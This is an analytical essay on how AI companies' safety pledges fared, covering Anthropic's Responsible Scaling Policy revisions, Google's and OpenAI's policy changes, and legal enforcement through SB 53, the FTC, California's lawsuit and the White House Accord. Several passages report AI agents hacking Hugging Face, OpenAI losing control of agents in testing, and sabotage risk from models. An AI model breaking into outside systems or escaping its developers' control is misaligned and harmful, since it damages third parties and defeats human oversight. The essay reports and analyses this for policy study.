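Companies write their own safety frameworks, so a framework's revision history is often the best record of how a pledge fared under pressure. Each revision has a date, so we can ask what the company would have given up at the time by keeping the old promise. The company usually also gives a reason, which shows whether it still accepts the rule. Suppose a company deletes its promise of outside testing a week before a test would have delayed a release. If it explains that the test didn't work and names a better one, it still treats testing as something it owes the public, but if it explains that its rivals don't test, it is disputing whether it owes the public testing at all. Timing alone can mislead, though, because companies also learn the most about a safeguard when they first have to use it.

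### Anthropic's policy before 2026

On 19 September 2023, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place. Anthropic called each set an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, hoping to fill them in later.

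Anthropic pledged to pause if its safeguards weren't ready in time. As late as 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

The promise always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the footnotes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version was broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it would have to press the US government to regulate.

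In its online log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) also listed four ways it had fallen short during the first year. For example, it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic evidently regarded the deadline as binding, since it reported missing it by only three days. But in three of the four cases it responded at least partly by changing the policy, for instance by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six. In the fourth case, the missing techniques, it committed to doing better without changing the policy.

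Two changes in 2025 followed the same pattern. In March Anthropic dropped a promise to define its tests for the next safety level by the time its models reached the current one. In May it activated the ASL-3 safeguards and narrowed their security standard so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the danger at this level came mainly from many users getting round the safeguards, and that theft by an employee would hardly affect that danger. That may well be right, but Anthropic reached this conclusion around the time the requirement took effect.

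The policy did create work for the company, however. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop increasingly accurate filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. This is the company's own account of its motives, and we can't check whether it would have built the filters anyway.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole document. The table compares the main provisions.

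| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause, unless rivals lack equivalent safeguards | Delay required only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Protection against theft of models by states | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the industry as a whole |
| Next threshold for automated AI research | A model that could do the job of an entry-level researcher | A model that could compress two years of AI progress into one |
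| Future safety work | Standards for higher levels, mostly undefined | A public "roadmap" of dated goals, which are not binding |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some unreleased models |

Anthropic dropped promises about safeguards it didn't yet have, but did not lower any it already had. It kept its ASL-3 safeguards and the channel through which staff can report violations anonymously. It also agreed that its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body with oversight powers in the company) would have to approve any report that justified a decision by arguing that Anthropic's models added little to the risk from other developers' models.

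The change to the research threshold is the most awkward for Anthropic. Under the old policy, if a model could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to develop an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. Version 3.0 no longer contained the threshold. However, Anthropic had already done some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required, by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

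### The company's reasons and its critics

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic moved its most demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry, adding that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The main reason given is a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on what all developers do, so if a careful company stopped while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

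Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. Thresholds had been hard to apply, because a model could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge and still leave experts unsure whether it was dangerous. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but nobody was persuaded when it was unclear whether a model had crossed one, and the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness. Some of the higher safeguards might also be impossible for a single company to put in place. The research organisation RAND had described its top security standard, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined its own higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

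The argument from competition depends on two claims that outsiders can't easily check: that Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes other companies safer, and that a pause wouldn't have influenced anyone. Williams and Freund doubt the second, because a company that stopped at great expense would have sent a credible signal that the danger was real, and this might have prompted governments to solve the collective action problem. A company that calls the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report and then justifies carrying on won't have the same effect.

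They nevertheless ended up fairly favourable to the change, though their first reaction was "rather negative". As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They thought a real pause unlikely in any case. Using the exception would have given the company a reason to understate how much risk it was adding, so they prefer that it dropped the promise openly. But they think Anthropic could have promised more that doesn't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of safety staff.

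The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is less forgiving. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but says it still broke them. He argues that people had relied on those promises, and that breaking them makes it harder to trust the next promise an AI company makes. In a follow-up, he calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and cites Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic won't meet the standards it recommends to others, its experiment in governing itself has largely failed.

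Anthropic's defenders can point out that anyone could have read the footnote containing the exception. But Williams and Freund, who accept most of the company's reasoning, say the company gave the impression that its promise to pause was binding and didn't correct people who thought so. If people would have trusted Anthropic less after reading the footnote, the company benefited from a stronger promise than the one it had written.

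### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. If it has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it matches them. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so but won't necessarily delay.

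The promises to delay don't cover the situation where several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is roughly how most people in the industry describe it now. The condition that *all* competitors be careful is also hard to meet. If there were five competitors, and each independently had an 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all five did would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

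In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had actually changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause was similar to the exception Anthropic had written six months earlier, and it too covered a hypothetical situation, since OpenAI did not claim that any rival had triggered it.

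A conditional promise can still express a norm. In Bicchieri's account, people who follow a norm also comply only if they expect enough others to, and few people would call them insincere. The company's starting point matters more. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy started with strict safeguards that the company could relax if rivals were lax, whereas the new one starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals are strict or Anthropic has a clear lead.

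Suppose Alder and Birch each want to be strict if the other is. If both promise to be strict unless the other is lax, both start out strict and neither has grounds to relax. With the same preferences, if both promise to be strict only once they have strong evidence that the other is, both start out lax and neither ever sees that evidence. A company that can't tell what its rivals are doing also stays at its starting point, and Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to know whether a situation applies. OpenAI's clause is therefore better designed in this respect than Anthropic's new appendix, although the words "may adjust" leave OpenAI a lot of discretion.

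### Whether Anthropic disputed the rule or its scope

Version 3.0 can be read as applicatory contestation, a dispute about whether an accepted norm covers a particular case. Anthropic still says that developers should have a strong argument for safety at each threshold, and it calls the industry-wide recommendations its "north star". It denies only that one developer has to meet them alone. It published its reasons, as the Seoul commitments require. In Stimmer's terms, Anthropic and its critics share a frame, the need to keep catastrophic risk low, but disagree about what action it requires.

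It can also be read as validity contestation, a dispute about whether the norm should exist. Anthropic says its earlier promise applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". If willingness to act alone was the core of the promise, a company that makes its conduct depend on others has abandoned it. Schmidt and Sikkink reasoned this way about torture, where claiming any exception amounts to attacking the ban.

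The old footnote doesn't settle the matter in Anthropic's favour. In the Nicaragua case, the United States invoked an exception and claimed that the facts fell within it. Anthropic instead wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" and changed the rule in advance. This is more like a state asserting a new right and waiting to see whether others accept it.

The correct reading depends on how we state the norm. Anthropic accepts that developers together should keep the risk low, but rejects the rule that a developer should stop on its own if it can't make its models safe. That rule matters most in practice because only it would restrain a company in the middle of a race, so this looks like validity contestation. Anthropic also made the Seoul promise to hold back a model in the extreme case, which is a version of the rejected rule, and it can't amend that promise by changing its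 own policy.

The objections to Anthropic came from researchers and commentators. Criticism from rival companies would have been more telling, but they were poorly placed to complain. The AI Safety Index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their promises to pause.

### The revisions that followed

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the next five months. Most of the changes were small, and they didn't all go in the same direction.

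In April, after readers asked about the missing promise, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where the appendix did not require it. Anthropic called this a clarification. The sentence commits the company to nothing, but Anthropic evidently thought readers expected the document to mention pausing. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

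Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" a capable team. The new one covered AI that could replace one of the few hundred or so specialists in the world whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic said the new threshold tracked the real danger better, but it also looks harder to cross.

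The threshold for automated research changed more than once. In version 3.1, Anthropic said it would count the threshold as crossed if AI doubled the rate of progress expected without its help and the trend "could lead" to further acceleration. If normal progress is a ninefold gain in a year (three times the computing power, used three times as efficiently), doubling the rate means two years' gains in one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, also requires progress to be double the fastest extended rate the company has ever observed without such help, and further acceleration now has to seem "likely".

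Anthropic explained that under the earlier wording, the threshold might be crossed while overall progress was constant or slowing, if AI was merely making up for a slowdown elsewhere. The objection is sensible, but the company was tightening the conditions for crossing the threshold while its own research was speeding up. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects AI companies to do this whenever a model that seems harmless crosses a line, but would rather they honoured thresholds even in cases they think shouldn't count.

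Version 3.4 also reduced the number of employees entitled to see the full Risk Reports. Anthropic had promised to show them to all staff with regular clearance, and now promised to show them to at least 200. It cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of some of the material.

The parts added in February have had some effect. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aimed to build an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that did at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished on 6 October. The company had been only moderately confident of success, so the goal wasn't trivial, but Anthropic itself judged whether the goal was met. In May, METR published an outside review of part of the first Risk Report, before the policy required one.

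### The threshold arrives

The threshold for automated research became a practical concern within months. In August, Axios reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company had no plan to release a stronger internal system, called Model 2, but it wasn't slowing development broadly.

On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

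Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) traces what happened next through Anthropic's filings for its stock market flotation. On 2 November the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had done so, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. Zinner found no separate announcement, and Anthropic had withheld some of the forecasts behind the judgement. METR, which had read an unredacted version of the August Risk Report, thought the public version understated the acceleration, so the new outside reviews at least produced a public disagreement.

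Under the old promise, reaching such a threshold without adequate safeguards would have required Anthropic to pause. Nobody can say exactly what would have counted as adequate, because the company never finished defining the higher levels. Version 3.4 required it to pursue ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, assess its models' behaviour systematically and report on all of this. It did not have to stop unless one of the conditions about competitors applied.

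Later in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nonetheless announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. According to The Geek, a Russian technology site, Anthropic also barred itself from using a new frontier model to research stronger ones for the first 14 days after training.

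A six-week delay matters in this industry because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. The delay also went further than Anthropic's investors had reason to expect. One of the main conclusions *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) drew from the October filing was that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own. But OpenAI had voluntarily paused training and shelved a model in September, so Anthropic may have had less reason to fear being the only company to hold back.

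The delay is odd evidence about pledges because no clear promise required it. Anthropic had deleted its duty to pause, then paused briefly nine months later. Perhaps it still felt obliged to. It may also prefer to decide for itself when and for how long to pause, which a binding promise would have prevented.

### Military customers

Google's best-known pledge dates from 2018, when thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. Google responded with AI principles that ruled out, among other things, building weapons, and surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. A few months later it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure that the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the necessary government certifications,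 so we can't treat the whole sum as the cost of the pledge.

In February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security. This was a fairly pure case of validity contestation, because they replaced the ban on weapons with a general undertaking to weigh benefits against risks and respect international law, rather than arguing that some project fell outside the ban. Human rights organisations and some employees objected. But Google was following its rivals. OpenAI had dropped its blanket ban on military uses a year earlier, and Meta had opened its models to American defence agencies in late 2024.

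Anthropic faced a similar choice on 24 February 2026, the day it published version 3.0. It did not allow customers to use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous lethal activities. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until the end of that week to relax its rules. Anthropic refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Defense Department labelled it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its own contract of up to $200 million and its business with other military contractors. OpenAI soon reached an agreement with the department and said the agreement contained similar limits.

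Within a week, then, the same board and chief executive had abandoned one promise because of competition and kept another at considerable expense. The promises differed in several ways that might explain this:

- The usage limits prohibited specific acts, so giving way would have been an obvious breach. The promise to pause depended on thresholds that experts couldn't apply with confidence.
- Keeping the limits could cost Anthropic a group of customers, while an open-ended pause could cost it its place at the frontier.
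- Anthropic could argue that a pause would achieve nothing if rivals carried on. That argument is weaker for surveillance, where a company can simply decline to take part.

Anthropic's conduct suggests that its principles are not only for show, but its refusal was narrower than some admirers supposed. By June the company had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. It kept its stated limits and continued to work with the security services on projects those limits did not rule out.

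### What the cases have in common

| Case | Cost of keeping the pledge, or of restraint | Reason given | Who objected | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google drops its weapons and surveillance pledge, February 2025 | Military contracts | Global competition; democracies should lead | Human rights groups, some staff | OpenAI and Meta had already loosened their rules |
| OpenAI adds a competitor clause, April 2025 | Hypothetical loss of ground to a rival | A rival's release may change the risks | AI Safety Index reviewers, of such retreats in general | Anthropic already had a similar exception |
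| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | Hypothetical loss of its place at the frontier | One company can't make the industry safe | Mowshowitz, Wildeford and, in part, Williams and Freund | Other leading companies also weakened such promises |
| Anthropic keeps its military usage limits, February 2026 | Government business | Opposition to domestic surveillance and autonomous killing | The Defense Department and the president | OpenAI signed an agreement, claiming similar limits |
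| Anthropic delays training, November 2026 | At least six weeks | Security and alignment needed to improve first | Some critics had already called its whole strategy reckless | OpenAI had paused training in September |

All three companies that loosened a pledge gave competition as a reason, which for Google included competition between countries. None said it had stopped caring about the underlying danger. This fits the compliance model, in which a rival's lead gives a company more to lose by keeping a promise, even if its sense of obligation stays the same. It would also fit a company that had never meant the promise and needed a respectable excuse.

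Five cases from three companies are enough to refute a sweeping claim. Anthropic's refusal in February shows that AI companies don't always give way when a restriction costs them money. Its policy rewrite in the same week shows that a company with a reputation for caution will sometimes drop its most important promise before anyone has tested it. We can't estimate from these cases how often either happens, because they became famous for something dramatic and so leave out promises that companies kept without fuss and promises that lapsed unnoticed. Anthropic appears so often partly because it publishes every version of its policy with a log of the changes, which makes it look less consistent than a company that quietly replaces one web page with another.

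Restraint can also benefit a company commercially. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice themselves. This could help a norm spread, but it means the practice also helped Anthropic recruit. Amodei adds that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

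The November delay is a good example of mixed motives. Better security protects both the public from stolen models and Anthropic's trade secrets. The announcement came shortly after the company's shares began trading, and HuffPost Greece, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that they were up 8%. If investors had feared that a six-week delay would make Anthropic lose its lead, the price would probably have fallen, though share prices move for many reasons. The delay also followed public criticism. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that on 18 November the Future of Life Institute published a statement, signed by Nobel laureates and a co-founder of xAI among others, that condemned Anthropic for racing to build AI that can improve itself.

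Amodei has said that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safeguards by January. That decision should be better evidence of Anthropic's commitment than the original announcement was, because an extension would have no fixed end, and if a competitor releases a stronger model in the meantime, each further week of delay will hurt Anthropic more than the last.

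## How AI pledges acquire legal and official consequences

No court could order Anthropic to extend its training delay, because the company never promised to. But other AI pledges can now have consequences that the companies don't control. A legislature can turn a voluntary practice into a legal duty, and a regulator or an investor can treat a broken promise as deception. A government can set dates for a pledge and call the companies in to discuss their progress.

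### Laws built on the companies' own frameworks

Suppose an AI company has never published a testing policy. If a law only requires the company to publish one, it can comply with a page that says it tests its models "where appropriate". If the law also requires the company to follow its policy, the state can punish it for skipping a test it promised, but with that wording it hasn't promised any particular test. Only a law that sets the standard itself, for instance by requiring an outside expert to test every major model, would make the company do something it hadn't chosen.

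California first tried to set the standard itself with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have imposed safety and testing obligations on developers of large models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and set up a working group instead, as the law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) recounts. The next year California enacted SB 53, the first law in the United States to regulate developers of frontier models. It requires those with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards and protects its model weights. Companies had been covering much the same topics voluntarily since 2023.

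SB 53 still allows a company to weaken its framework, but the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The companies had already promised in Seoul to give reasons for such changes, so the law mainly adds a deadline and a penalty. It also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks.

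New York's RAISE Act is similar. The European Union's AI Act goes further, because it requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks whether or not they have promised to. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet these duties. A company that doesn't sign it has to show in some other way that it complies.

| Law | What the authorities can enforce | Maximum penalty | When it applies |
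|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publishing a framework, following it, and reporting serious incidents | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Publishing and following a framework, and reporting serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | From January 2027 |
| AI Act (EU), with the code of practice | Assessing and reducing systemic risks to a standard that the European Commission can review | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; the Act set August 2026 for the start of the Commission's power to fine |

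Most of the leading companies accepted the code's safety chapter. In *The Week in AI Governance*, Mowshowitz lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral among the companies that agreed to sign the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the other chapters overreach, and Meta refused to sign at all. Mowshowitz thinks the code considerably strengthens the signatories' commitments and expects that even Anthropic will have to do more than before. Mistral agreed to sign even though it had missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework.

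The size of the penalty matters in the compliance model, where a company keeps its promise if reputation, legal risk and felt obligation together at least equal the cost (R + L + N ≥ C). When journalists lost interest, Birch's R was $1 million, its L was $2 million and its N was zero, against a cost of $5 million. Even a certain fine of $1 million would raise L only to $3 million, and Birch would still stop testing. If Birch's annual turnover were $1 billion, an EU fine could reach $30 million. A 10% chance of that fine would raise L by $3 million, and Birch would keep testing. California's law may still work through R, because a lawsuit by the state would renew journalists' interest.

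SB 53 also allows disputes over what a promise requires to go to court. In February 2026 The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards were required only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. This is applicatory contestation, like Meta's dispute over what counts as sharing information. Nobody has the authority to settle Meta's dispute, but California's attorney general could take OpenAI's to a judge.

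### When a broken promise is deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can treat a company's broken promise as an unfair or deceptive business practice even if no law required the company to make the promise. It has done this for years with privacy policies. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier FTC order, which came from a case about broken privacy promises.

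To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. Some versions of Birch's testing pledge would therefore be much riskier than others:

- "An outside expert has tested this model." If nobody tested it, the statement is false, and customers who care about safety may have relied on it.
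- "We will have every future model tested." If Birch meant this and later changed its mind, the promise wasn't false when Birch made it. The FTC would need evidence that Birch never intended to keep it, or that Birch went on advertising the promise after abandoning it.
- "We believe companies should have their models tested." This is almost impossible to disprove.

A company therefore often takes a greater legal risk by announcing that it has kept a pledge than by making the pledge. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It normally has to obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company violates that order, as happened with Facebook.

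However, an investigation can reveal things that researchers can't observe. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the agency plans to demand information from OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, and to seek testimony from their top executives. If Birch's directors had written to one another that the pledge was only for the press, such a demand might uncover those messages.

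The FTC confirmed the investigation on 30 September 2026, the day after the companies signed the White House Accord. The investigation began before OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, so the Accord can't have prompted it. The agency will probably look at harm from rogue AI systems as well as misleading claims. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, notes that the agency hasn't said whether it has found any violations.

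The FTC had already taken an interest in AI companies' promises, though mostly promises of political neutrality. In July it proposed a policy on companies that secretly steer their chatbots towards a political position. Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* explains that a company might break the rules by promising neutrality and then deliberately favouring one side. The proposal covers implied promises as well as stated ones. The same reasoning could apply to safety promises, but only if the FTC chooses to pursue them.

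#### California's case against OpenAI

California has gone further than the FTC. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company days later.

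These allegations concern OpenAI's statements about what it was already doing, which are the easiest statements to prove false. The state's two claims rest on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53 may have been a poor fit because it mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A break-in at another company might fall far short of those thresholds.

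OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also said that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The lawsuit may single out OpenAI for a shared problem, but other companies' failures wouldn't make OpenAI's assurances accurate.

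IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court could count many more violations if it treated each misleading statement, or each customer who saw one, separately. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates, which could cost far more. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

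Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law (Platkin LLP, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They are asking for court orders rather than money. Private plaintiffs under this law generally must show that they lost money or property, which could be difficult for a group whose main objection is that AI endangers everyone.

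#### What companies tell investors

Securities law works on the same principle but protects investors. Shareholders can sue if a company deceives them about something important and they lose money as a result. They usually have to prove that the company acted deliberately or recklessly, unless the false statement is in the documents for a first sale of shares. Courts also tend to dismiss general statements such as "we take safety seriously" as sales talk that no investor would rely on.

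These rules encourage companies to be pessimistic, because a company that has warned investors of a danger is harder to sue for hiding it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that Anthropic warned investors in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The rules can also lead companies to disclose information about their pledges. For example, Anthropic disclosed in its share-sale filings that it had crossed its threshold for automated research.

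Securities law is a poor substitute for a safety law, though. If Birch secretly skips its tests, releases a model early and makes a large profit, its shareholders have lost nothing. They would have a claim only if the truth came out and the share price fell.

### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It followed a summer in which several of these companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. The text, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length, describes four layers of control:

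1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The Accord contains no penalty and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out. A board committee could therefore learn that the controls had failed and tell nobody outside the company.

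The Accord's wording is also weak. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* carries a critique by a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States for national security risks. By law, that committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The Accord's signatories wrote that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. The former official says any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could show that such a sentence was false. The official adds that the word "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly and set standards.

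This criticism is slightly too strong. The signatories wrote in the closing lines that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. That is a promise, and a company that never hired an auditor would clearly have broken it. But the signatories didn't define "robust" controls, so a company with weak controls could still say it had complied.

When Trump called the Accord "morally binding", he in effect conceded that nobody could enforce it as a contract. The concession doesn't rule out a deception claim, since a promise can mislead people without being legally binding.

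#### The dates set in December

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set dates. The table combines the White House's statement, as CNA reported it, with a passage quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik.

| Layer | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 | What remains open |
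|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | When the technical controls must work, and how strict the standards must be |
| Internal team | Form the team | – | Its size and powers |
| External auditor | Hire one | – | When the audit must finish, and who sees it |
| Board committee | – | "Aim" to meet and review compliance | What happens if it doesn't meet |

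None of these dates had arrived by 5 December, so no company could yet have missed one. The first deadline for technical controls requires companies only to announce a plan, and the wording for the board committee is weaker than the rest. Still, the dates are an improvement, because from January a company without an auditor will have to justify missing the deadline.

A government can set a deadline without the power to enforce it. According to PYMNTS, the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. Banks can't treat that deadline as optional, because the central bank supervises them and can impose requirements. The AI task force has no comparable legal authority under the Accord, so its influence depends on how much the companies want to stay on good terms with the administration.

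### Government review before release

In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, made voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release (RTTNews' *U.S. Government Steps Up AI Oversight With New Testing Agreements*). At the start of June Trump signed an executive order that led to a broader framework, which officials reviewed with several companies on 3 and 4 August.

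Under this framework, companies may give the government a model up to 30 days before its public release. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity and protection against insiders, along with safeguards for the companies' intellectual property. The threshold that determines which models qualify is classified.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the June order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed it, but he complained, Newsday reported, that the administration was only now rebuilding something it had "hastily dismantled" in its first year. The Biden administration had made its own testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024.

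Expert testers with early access can find dangers that outsiders could not find by reading a company's website. But as Forlini reported, the White House did not plan to publish the framework, so other people may never learn that a company withheld a model or ignored a warning. Rivals and customers could not then criticise the company, and a deception claim would be hard to bring. The Accord has the opposite weakness, since anyone can read its promises but no government tester checks the models. It would be more useful to let testers keep technical details secret but publish a list of the models they had received, with the dates.

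The review may also be less voluntary than it looks, because a company might submit a model for fear of losing contracts or export permission, even though no law requires it to. The government is a large customer and has other ways to punish a company, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon. This pressure works much like L in the compliance model, but unlike a statutory fine, it has no published limit and is hard to challenge in court.

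### Flexible enforcement or a way to avoid regulation

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the most developed case for the Accord. It argues that because the promises are public, the FTC could punish a company that breaks them, so the government could enforce them without writing detailed rules that might soon be out of date. Companies can choose an auditor without a government licensing scheme. If something goes wrong, the audits should help courts distinguish recklessness from an accident that accepted practice would not have prevented.

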